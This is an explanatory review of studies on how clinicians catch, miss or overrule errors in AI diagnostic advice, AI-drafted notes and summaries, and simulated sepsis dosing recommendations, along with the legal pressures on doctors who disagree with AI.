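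Something like this may have happened in the study. For two women with low blood pressure, the displays favoured giving neither fluids nor drugs to raise it. Many of the doctors disagreed, and one worked out that liver disease was probably damaging the patient's kidneys, which made a higher blood pressure more important. But when other suggestions surprised them, doctors thought of new justifications and then followed the suggestions. Doctors especially liked statistics from similar patients, which one called "true data". These statistics may well be accurate, but a doctor can still draw the wrong conclusion from them about what a treatment does.

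What the software shows about each past case may matter as much as the choice of cases. Sivaraman and colleagues compare two earlier experiments with opposite results. Chen and colleagues found that similar examples led to better decisions than explanations based on features of the case, while Prinster and colleagues, who studied chest X-rays, found that heatmaps worked better than similar examples. But Chen's participants saw several examples and whether the AI had been right about each, which is direct evidence of whether to trust it on the next case. Prinster's participants saw only one similar image, which does not provide that evidence.

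### Better judgement or more agreement

None of these displays clearly made clinicians reject more wrong advice than the answer alone did. Step-by-step reasoning came closest to improving their judgement, because radiologists accepted more correct diagnoses with it than with a short answer, and no more wrong ones. The list of five made them follow wrong diagnoses more often, though this may be partly because of which cases GPT-4 got wrong. Members of the public judging moles agreed with the AI more often when given any of the explanations, whether the AI was right or wrong.

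An explanation can improve judgement only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. GPT-4V's explanations of skin images often looked the same either way, because it had been asked to justify whatever the AI predicted. Citations are more promising. CORA was wrong about a third of the time when most physicians found no support in its citations, but only 7% of the time when most found support. The absence of support was the more useful signal, and physicians who noticed it almost always kept a correct answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest making missing support easier to notice by having the software warn doctors when its search finds only weak evidence and indicate whether a source establishes the answer or merely covers the same subject.

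## Planted errors in AI-written messages, notes and chart summaries

When an AI suggests a diagnosis, the doctor has one claim or a short list of claims to judge. An AI-written note or chart summary contains dozens of claims, most of them correct, and the doctor has to check them against a conversation or record that may run to hundreds of sentences. The text can also mislead by leaving facts out. A doctor may notice a false statement because it seems odd, but nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing.

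Missing facts are common in notes drafted by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which missing facts made up 54% to 86% of all errors. They also ran 142 acted or invented consultations through three commercial scribes and confirmed at least one failure in 31% of the notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that were impossible because the consultations took place by telephone.

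Careful checking uses up much of the time that a draft saves. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had general practitioners summarise simulated records of ten consultations each. The doctors took a median of just over seven minutes to read a record, in a country where a standard appointment lasts ten minutes. GPT-4 read and summarised the same records in a median of 16 seconds, but a doctor who checks its summary against the whole record still has to spend about seven minutes reading.

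### Replies to patients' messages

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors planted in four of the drafts. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

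In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty AI-written drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the one in the reply about the child. One physician caught all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that the physician checked it.

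Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts made physicians less vigilant. They also mention fatigue and a tendency to stop considering other diagnoses once the AI's answer seems plausible. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations. It also didn't include physicians who wrote their own replies, so we don't know how many would have overlooked the blood clot or the ketoacidosis without a draft.

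These physicians had a relatively easy text to check because most of the information they needed was in a patient's message. Checking is harder when the evidence is spread across a long record.

### How often reviewers notice missing and false statements

Fox and colleagues collected the published figures on how well people detect errors in clinical text. They cite the simulation by Biro and colleagues, as well as tests of physicians by Ben Abacha and colleagues, of radiologists by Shen and colleagues, and of clinicians in *CARE* (2026) by Bedi, Lin and colleagues.

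| Study | What reviewers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted replies, with the patient's message | Caught about a quarter to a third of missing facts, and about the same share of false statements |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Clinical texts with one false statement or none | Two physicians classified 81% and 69% of texts correctly |
| Shen and colleagues | Texts with missing words | 12 radiologists caught 42% to 92%, with a mean of 61.8% |
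| Bedi and colleagues | AI summaries, with the source document | Three clinicians found 50.4% of missing facts |

The percentages measure different things. The physicians tested by Ben Abacha and colleagues only had to decide whether each text contained an error, which they could sometimes get right by guessing. The radiologists were looking for missing words, and the surrounding text showed where words were missing.

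These studies don't show that missing facts are harder to notice than false statements, though one would expect them to be. Biro and colleagues found similar rates for both, but with only four faulty drafts. The reply about the child was an unusual case of missing information because it replaced the emergency with a stomach virus, which gave physicians a wrong statement to notice.

Bedi and colleagues provide another rough comparison. Without AI help, their clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the missing facts and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences. But one of the three clinicians rewrote most summaries from scratch, and so would have removed some unsupported sentences without noticing a problem.

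A doctor who has only the summary can suspect that a fact is missing if the text hints at it, for instance by listing a blood thinner without a reason for it. A summary that omits both the drug and the reason gives no such hint. A doctor who also has the source document can go through it sentence by sentence and check whether each important fact appears in the summary.

The clinicians studied by Bedi and colleagues overlooked half of the missing facts, even though they had the source in front of them, were told to highlight important missing content, and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. Fox and colleagues consider 50.4% an optimistic upper bound on what clinicians would find.

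Part of the shortfall may be disagreement about what belongs in a summary. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which facts were important and missing, with a human-written summary as a guide. Without help, one clinician found 70% of these facts, another 63% and the third 20%. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of those matched GPT-5's list. A clinician who didn't highlight a fact on that list may have read it and decided that it didn't belong in the summary.

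### Hospital summaries with natural errors

Researchers don't start with a complete list of the errors an AI makes on its own, so most who study these errors rely on clinicians' opinions of the text and can't say how many the clinicians missed.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, compared physician-written and AI-generated versions of the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened in hospital. For each of 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health in New York, they took the account written by the patient's own physicians and generated another with a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents, doctors in specialist training, edited both versions without knowing the source of either. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each version.

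The residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions and rated the AI versions as more complete, but also as containing more false statements. They judged the physician-written version more accurate in 52 of 200 ratings, usually only slightly, and the AI version more accurate in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129.

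Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better. But the residents may have read the AI's polished text less critically, and the physicians in the messaging simulation often edited drafts without fixing the errors. The senior physicians' ratings don't show which explanation is right, because nobody counted the errors before the residents began editing.

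Suppose an AI draft starts with four errors and a physician's draft with two, and the residents correct half the errors in each. The edited AI draft then has two errors and the physician's has one, although the residents checked both equally well. The NYU results show that false statements survived the editing, which is concerning, but they can't show that the AI drafts made residents careless.

Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too little for the residents to detect subtle errors. A doctor who has treated the patient for a week can also check the summary against memory, and may notice that it leaves out a bad reaction to a drug.

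Studies differ on whether AI drafts leave out more than doctors do. At NYU, reviewers found the AI summaries more complete, and reviewers in a study by Shemtob and colleagues judged GPT-4 less likely to omit important information. But in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated the AI versions as less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physician-written summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. These are all opinions about the quality of a text, so they don't show whether a doctor about to sign it would notice what was wrong.

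### The Stanford pilot

Stanford researchers tested their own summary tool, MedAgentBrief, in a hospital. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. For ten weeks from August 2025, the tool gave 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit a draft summary for each of their patients every morning. They could use or ignore the drafts. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports the results, which appeared in a medical journal in May 2026.

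In feedback on 100 summaries, physicians reported missing facts in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. They rated 88 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm, 21 as having mild potential and one as likely to cause moderate harm.

The summary with the moderate rating correctly described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day treatment course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could easily have concluded that the tablets were a continuation of the treatment. Independent reviewers decided the summary posed no risk, so clinicians may disagree about whether a missing fact matters even when they know about it.

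The conference abstract *MedAgentBrief* describes a pilot whose main outcome was physician-reported potential for harm. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed. If a physician overlooked a missing fact, the summary counted as complete, so the 25% is a minimum and the pilot does not show how often physicians missed errors.

April Liang, a Stanford physician who helped write the study, found the drafts especially useful for patients with long stays she had met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which she had not been fully aware of. She was also less able to check such drafts from memory, so doctors may be least likely to notice gaps in the summaries that help them most.

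The physicians believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the hospital's computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. The researchers think revising a draft felt like less work than writing one. If physicians can misjudge their time by that much, their reports of how thoroughly they check a draft may also be unreliable.

### What clinicians report about their own checking

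Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 health professionals at a university hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of these, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, typically for discharge summaries and referral letters. They said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in the record.

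Nearly two-thirds of these users (36 of 56) had found an error that could have affected a patient if left in. They said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who hadn't found one. Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more also have more chances to find one.

Users who trusted the AI more also reported checking less. This fits automation bias, though Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may instead concentrate on the documents where they expect errors. The researchers relied on clinicians' descriptions of their own habits and did not examine any drafts, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations or give a rate of missed errors.

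Even if the 70% figure were accurate, we could infer little from it about missing facts. A clinician can confirm that every line of a draft is true without noticing what the AI left out. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend comparing the draft with the source record instead of reading it for plausibility.

### Links from each sentence to its source

Linking each statement in a summary to the supporting part of the record can make that comparison quicker. NYU Langone added such links after its study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Small told the magazine that clinicians need to know an AI can make mistakes and still convince them it is right.

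*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes software that pairs each sentence in a summary with the most similar sentence in the original note. It finds the match by converting the sentences into sets of numbers that represent their meaning. When the clinician clicks on a summary sentence, the note opens beside it with the matching sentence highlighted.

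The 46 clinicians and medical students who tried the software in 2023 and 2024 gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. They said it saved them from searching through whole notes. But Parambath and colleagues did not measure whether anyone caught more errors, and two of the three researchers work for Abstractive Health, which makes the software.

A sentence in the record can also resemble the AI's statement without supporting it. "Continue 5 mg daily" and "continue 50 mg daily" are almost identical, and a clinician who sees a highlighted match may not read closely enough to notice the difference. The software highlights only one sentence, even if another sentence in the same note qualifies it. Dermatology doctors who thought a citation supported a wrong answer usually accepted that answer, and a link to a patient's record could give the same false reassurance.

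The main limitation of links is that they can only start from sentences that exist. In the Stanford antibiotics case, a link would have led the physician to a note confirming the switch to tablets, and the physician might then not have looked for the reason behind it. Links should therefore help more with invented content than with missing facts. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds of error in summaries, giving half of the clinicians links, and counting the errors each group catches.

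### Automatic checks for missing facts

Software can also search the source for facts missing from the summary. Usually, a second LLM reads the consultation transcript and the note and reports any problems. Fox and colleagues, whose company runs such a checker, tested how well it works by planting errors in notes they had first made as complete as possible. They removed a fact in 293 cases and added or altered a statement in 202.

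They ran eight versions of the checker and compared its ratings of each faulty note and the intact original. It rated the faulty note as worse 79% to 94% of the time when they had added or altered something, but only 50% to 63% of the time when they had removed something. Guessing would give 50%. The checker had the full transcript throughout, so access to the source was not enough to detect omissions reliably. Rewording the instructions or asking the model eight times did not solve the problem.

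Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had the checker first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This version flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete notes, and it named the missing fact. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

Flags this accurate are worth a doctor's attention, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a note is complete. Suppose 250 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The version that names missing facts would flag about 62 of them, along with 20 complete notes, so three out of four flags would be right. Of the 918 notes without a flag, about 188 (20%) would still lack an important fact, compared with 25% of all notes before the check.

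The checker did worst when a fact missing from one section of the note still appeared in another, for example when a finding was gone from the examination section but the doctor's conclusions still mentioned it. In a smaller test on notes of this kind, the version of the checker that names missing facts caught none of 33. Fox and colleagues found no published figures on whether people notice such gaps.

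The same version flagged 52% of the commercial scribes' real notes that had a confirmed missing fact and 22% of those with no confirmed failure. Some of the flags in the second group were probably right, because real notes leave out more than the test notes did.

### Showing the flags to clinicians

Bedi and colleagues showed clinicians flags from CARE, a system in which an LLM rates how important each sentence in the source is and how likely it is to be missing from the summary. CARE highlights the sentences that score high enough on both. The researchers set the cut-offs using documents with known missing facts, so that on average the system should leave no more than 15% of those facts unflagged.

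The reader study was preliminary. The three clinicians, who all co-authored the paper, completed 75 reviews of summaries of consultations and hospital records, 37 with flags and 38 without. The flags came from an earlier version of the system and covered only 56.7% of the missing facts.

| Share of missing facts | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
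| Highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |

The main result is the rise to 79.0%, but that figure includes facts that CARE flagged even if the clinician ignored the flag. Clinicians' own detection rose by only 9.9 points, to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The other 18.7 points are facts that CARE flagged but clinicians did not highlight, about a third of all the missing facts it flagged. Clinicians may have dismissed these flags, or seen no need to highlight what the software had already marked.

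The flags do not seem to have made clinicians search less elsewhere. CARE left 43.3% of the missing facts unflagged, and clinicians found about 51% of these (22.3 of the 43.3 percentage points), almost exactly their rate without flags. This comparison is rough, because the unflagged facts may have been easier or harder to find than the rest. In mammography, by contrast, readers missed many more of the unmarked cancers when they used AI.

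The flags also did not appear to improve the final summaries. When GPT-5 checked the edited versions, the rate of missing facts had fallen by about 12 points whether or not the clinicians had seen flags. Reviews took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without. CARE showed about 25 flags per review, and fewer than one in five pointed to a fact on GPT-5's list.

That burden grows with the length of the record. In a separate test on hospital discharge summaries, the source notes averaged 358 sentences, and CARE had to highlight 236 of them to meet its target, so a doctor who checked every flag would read about two-thirds of the record.

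## Overruling the AI and calling for senior help in simulated sepsis care

A doctor can check a suspected error in an AI-written note against the record, but there may be no record that settles a disagreement with an AI about how to treat a patient. In that case, the doctor has to follow the AI, overrule it or ask a more senior colleague. Festor and colleagues gave intensive care physicians these choices in a simulated ward of sepsis patients at Imperial College London.

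### Why nobody knows the right dose

Sepsis can lower blood pressure until the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, usually noradrenaline. Too little treatment can lead to organ failure and death. But excess fluid builds up and can also damage organs. Too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

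The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines (2026) suggest giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient, based on low-certainty evidence. If the organs still lack blood after that, the guidelines allow either a generous or a restrictive approach, depending on the patient. The review *Sepsis* notes that two trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in deaths between restrictive fluids and the comparison treatment. Some patients may still do better with more fluid and others with less, but a trial's average result can't show which. For vasopressors, the guidelines give a target blood pressure, and clinicians adjust the dose to reach it.

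Physicians with identical information choose very different fluid doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed 19 of the physicians in the simulation. Before they saw any advice, their doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml per hour.

The researchers had no correct dose to compare with, so they planted extreme ones. They had described four such hazards in an earlier paper, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). One was giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Another was giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Yet in a database of intensive care records, clinicians had withheld treatment in this second way in 53.7% of the instances of very low pressure. The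 researchers suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. So "unsafe" in this research means that experts consider a dose dangerous, though a doctor at the bedside may occasionally have a good reason to give it.

### Six patients in a simulated ward

All 38 physicians had worked in adult intensive care for at least two months. Each saw six patients in turn, represented by a mannequin the physician could examine. The room also had a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the nurse and gave standard answers to questions.

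After assessing the patient, the physician prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. The physician also rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and said whether they wanted senior help or a second opinion. A screen by the bed then showed the AI's doses and four explanations for them. The physician rated their agreement with the AI and answered the earlier questions again, and could change the doses.

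Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if the patient were about to receive them automatically. This is a stricter test than disagreement, because a physician who prescribed 100 ml of fluid per hour might disagree with an AI that recommended 150 ml but see no danger in the higher dose and let it run.

The AI's advice was unsafe for two of each physician's six patients, or 76 of 228 cases. In one unsafe case, the patient had infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure, and the AI recommended a large increase in vasopressor.

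| | Before advice | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for senior help or a second opinion | 40% | 36% | 57% |
| Would stop the AI's doses | – | 29% | 83% |
| Would stop them or asked for help | – | – | 92% |

Physicians could clearly tell most of the unsafe advice from the safe advice. The paper's abstract states that they "rejected" 92% of the unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases in which the physician would have asked for help but let the doses run. The percentages imply that physicians stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, asked for help without stopping the AI in about seven more, and did neither in the remaining six.

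Festor and colleagues count the seven as protected because a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. But no senior colleague reviewed it, and the senior physicians in the experiment stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves. At that rate, a senior colleague would have stopped about six of the seven.

### Who asked for help

Unsafe advice raised physicians' requests for a colleague's opinion from 40% to 57%. Requests fell slightly after safe advice, but the drop was not statistically significant. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who disagreed with the AI were less inclined to consult a colleague if they had already recorded their own answer. The intensive care physicians had all recorded their own doses first, yet many still wanted help when the AI's doses were very different.

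However, most of the requests came from physicians who would have stopped the AI without help. The percentages imply about 43 requests after unsafe advice, about 36 of them from physicians who caught the danger. That is 57% of this group, compared with seven of the 13 physicians (54%) who missed it. Physicians seem to have asked for help as a general precaution rather than specifically when they were about to make a mistake.

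One result suggests otherwise. For one patient, unsafe advice shifted the vasopressor doses of the group as a whole, but no shift was apparent among physicians who had not asked for help. Physicians swayed by the AI may have felt unsure enough to want a second opinion. There were too few cases to be confident in either pattern.

Experience made a much larger difference. Physicians with less than five years in intensive care asked for help 70% of the time, compared with 28% for those with more experience. Junior physicians stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%. When requests for help were also counted, the figures were 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors, and neither of these differences between the groups was significant. Festor and colleagues conclude that juniors may need access to senior advice to use some AI tools safely.

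Senior advice was easy to ask for in the simulation because junior physicians didn't have to wake a consultant at night or wait for one to finish with another patient. If they asked as often in a hospital, a junior with ten patients would call about seven times, and seniors might respond more slowly or less carefully as the calls added up. The simulation also couldn't capture how a real request might fail if a junior describing the case over the phone passed on the AI's view along with the facts.

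### A nurse who argued with the physician

For one of the two patients for whom the AI gave unsafe advice, the nurse tried to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. The nurse had three attempts, using a script that mentioned the technology's benefits, its limits and the legal position.

In 36 of 38 cases, the physician kept their original decision. In the other two, a junior physician who had intended to stop an unsafe recommendation agreed to let it go ahead. Nobody changed from accepting an unsafe recommendation to stopping it, although few had accepted one in the first place. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the points the nurse raised could have prevented the two reversals.

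The 5% is a poor measure of how much colleagues influence each other, because the physicians had just met this nurse, who could only follow a script. A consultant who favoured the AI's doses would probably have persuaded more juniors, and in that case escalation could make a decision worse.

### Physicians can reject a dose and still be swayed by it

Physicians changed at least one of their doses in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's recommended doses. Safe and unsafe recommendations did not differ significantly in influence, measured as how far physicians moved towards the advice. That seems hard to reconcile with physicians stopping 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

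The two results are compatible because a physician can stop the AI's dose and still be influenced by it. Suppose a physician prescribes 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, the AI recommends 0.60, and the physician stops the AI's dose but raises their own to 0.20. The researchers would record a successful stop, although the physician has doubled the dose and the AI's influence is 0.2.

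Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, but only 0.01 after safe advice. For comparison, the first doses chosen by physicians in Nagendran and colleagues' study differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.04. Fluid doses changed less after unsafe advice (40 ml per hour) than after safe advice (80 ml per hour). An extreme recommendation may therefore anchor the dose of one drug even when the physician recognises it as dangerous, and the stopping rate does not measure this effect.

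### The cost of stopping safe advice

Physicians would also have stopped about 44 of the 152 safe recommendations. This under-reliance would matter more in a hospital than in the simulation because most of a working system's advice should be safe.

If an AI made 1,000 recommendations and 50 were unsafe, physicians who stopped advice at the same rates as in the simulation would stop about 42 of the unsafe recommendations and 276 of the safe ones. Only 13% of the stops would prevent a dangerous dose, compared with 59% in the simulation, where a third of the advice was unsafe.

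Not all 276 would be mistakes, since the physician may have had an equally safe dose in mind. But developers hope these systems will improve on current treatment, and to do so, an AI must sometimes recommend doses that most doctors would not choose. To a doctor at the bedside, an unusual dose that would help the patient can look much like a dangerous one, a problem Festor and colleagues call the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A physician who stops every unusual dose avoids the dangerous ones but also withholds those that would help the patient.

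### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked properly for 19 of the 38. These 19 were less experienced than the whole group; 32% were seniors, compared with 55% overall.

Physicians looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Physicians did not look significantly more at the explanations, or go back to the chart, monitor or patient to find out what was wrong.

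The study provides limited evidence about the explanations. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to test a difference of that size. The explanations for each patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even close study would not have revealed that a dose was dangerous. The experiment therefore could not show whether better explanations would have helped.

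Physicians had little reason to recheck the patient's data either. They had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so a dose several times larger would look wrong without further checking. It would be more worrying if they also didn't recheck the data when the error was subtle, such as a dose that was fine for most patients but dangerous for one with kidney failure.

Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations as useful overall, at 3.2 out of 4, but gave only 1.4 to the list of similar cases from the AI's training data. The ratings did not correlate with how much the physicians had looked at each explanation. Developers may therefore learn little about which explanations doctors use by asking which ones they find useful.

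### Extreme doses and no time pressure

The 83% stopping rate is probably higher than it would be in a hospital. The unsafe doses were extreme by design, and specialists in the researchers' own group agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels when they tried out the cases. Real systems also make mistakes that are much closer to reasonable treatment. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, an experiment on urgent medical decisions, instead planted wrong recommendations for borderline interventions so that the mistakes would look realistic.

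The physicians also had as long as they wanted, and took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. They had no other patients to deal with, whereas intensive care physicians constantly switch between urgent tasks. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues relied on AI more when they had ten seconds per image, although that is far less time than a doctor would normally take to choose a dose.

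The questions may also have helped physicians overrule the AI. Every physician had to commit to a dose before seeing the AI's, and was then asked directly whether to stop it. A doctor at work might see the AI's dose first, with nothing to suggest it could be dangerous. The physicians also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients, which was another reason for caution.

Sivaraman and colleagues tested less obvious errors in late 2025 and reported the results in October 2026. They gave 228 American critical care physicians written vignettes of complicated sepsis cases, with advice from a real model. The model's recommendations had looked better than doctors' decisions across 6,928 past patients, but not in the complicated cases. For each vignette, physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. Five specialists had rated every combination beforehand, and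 the highest-rated ones counted as optimal.

Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the AI. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI's poor advice therefore did not lower the quality of their decisions overall. It may even have improved it by making physicians think again, and one felt as if "someone else was watching over me".

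Physicians still showed signs of automation bias. They chose the AI's exact treatment in 26.8% of decisions, while physicians without AI chose the same treatment in 8.0%, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But many physicians given poor advice chose a treatment one step away from it, for instance by accepting the recommended fluids and changing the vasopressor. These nearby treatments were far more likely to be optimal than ones further away. Asking physicians only whether they would stop the AI would miss these partial corrections.

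The physicians could not ask for help, so the experiment can't show whether realistic errors would lead them to call for senior help more or less often. Physicians can see that something is wrong when a dose is extreme, but they may not notice a poor but plausible dose, and then they would have no reason to call anyone.

### Triage, referral and an AI that gives no answer

Triage and referral are also forms of escalation. A family doctor who suspects cancer refers the patient to a specialist, and a nurse who suspects a heart attack sends the patient to the emergency department. If an AI wrongly rates such a patient as low risk, the patient may never reach the person who could correct the mistake.

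No triage or referral experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured whether wrong AI advice changes how often clinicians escalate. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* found no study in which AI reduced unnecessary referrals by an independent standard. One urgent care study compared the referrals that the AI and the doctors recommended, not those that patients received. In an experiment on strep throat, AI improved clinicians' predictions, but they ordered more confirmatory tests for patients without the infection. The testing rate was 30% with a standard scoring system and 45% or 51% with the AI, depending on the type of explanation it gave. Ordering a test is another way to handle doubt about an AI's answer and can be cheaper than a referral, but these patients did not need the tests.

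Referral for suspected cancer would suit an experiment that plants errors in an algorithm's output. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, British general practitioners said how likely they were to refer each patient, first without the algorithm's output and then with it. National guidance sets the referral threshold at a 3% risk of cancer. Researchers could show some doctors an estimate of 1% for patients whose true risk is 5%, and count how many decided against a referral they had planned.

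*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the closest recent experiment, tested how 259 American clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure. They worked without AI, with inaccurate AI predictions, or with a system that withheld the inaccurate predictions. Inaccurate predictions made their treatment decisions significantly less accurate, leading them to treat some patients who did not need treatment and to leave others untreated who did.

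Withholding the predictions restored much of the lost accuracy, but clinicians were still more likely to undertreat patients than when they had no AI at all. This increase occurred only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong, much as a reader of mammograms may relax when the software marks nothing. If so, when a prediction is uncertain, the system should display a message that says so and recommends a second opinion, instead of leaving the space blank.

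### Legal risk for doctors who disagree with AI

Doctors may also follow an AI because they fear the consequences of overruling it. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported in November on research with mock juries. Researchers use these in place of real trials because there are few legal precedents. The main studies date from May 2025 and March 2026.

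In the first, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist facing a lawsuit for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The researchers varied what an AI had found and whether the jurors learned how often it was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
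|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its findings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist looked worse after overruling a correct AI than after missing the same bleed without AI. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told Brown University that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect". Learning about the AI's false alarms removed the difference in the brain bleed case but had much less effect in the cancer case.

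The AI was right in every case where it disagreed with the radiologist. A malpractice suit requires an injured patient, so a radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm will hardly ever face a jury. A radiologist who doubts an AI's finding therefore has a legal reason to order another scan. If the finding is false, the patient has an unnecessary scan, but a radiologist who dismisses a real finding may lose in court. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high" and that patients end up with anxiety and extra tests.

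A radiologist who orders a scan for this reason has weighed the evidence and reached their own view, but acts against it to protect themselves. This is not automation bias, but researchers can't distinguish the two if they count only final decisions. Training doctors to be sceptical of AI would not change this self-protective behaviour.

Fear of lawsuits should push doctors to follow false alarms more than to accept a false all-clear, because a radiologist who spots a cancer that the AI missed has no reason to fear saying so. But a radiologist who also misses the cancer may get some protection from the AI's good record, as the 34.0% in the brain bleed case suggests.

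The order of reading also matters to jurors. In the second study, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% sided against the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may protect radiologists legally even where it doesn't improve accuracy.

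Overruling an AI's treatment advice may be less risky if the advice is unusual. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy at either a standard or a nonstandard dose. American adults rated how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7:

| The AI recommended | Physician accepted | Physician rejected |
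|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

When the AI recommended a standard dose, a physician who rejected it was judged less reasonable than one who accepted it, but there was no significant difference when the AI recommended a nonstandard dose. German physicians, whose profession supplies expert witnesses to the country's courts, made similar judgments. A physician who gave the standard dose scored 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when it had not, and the same was true of one who gave the nonstandard dose.

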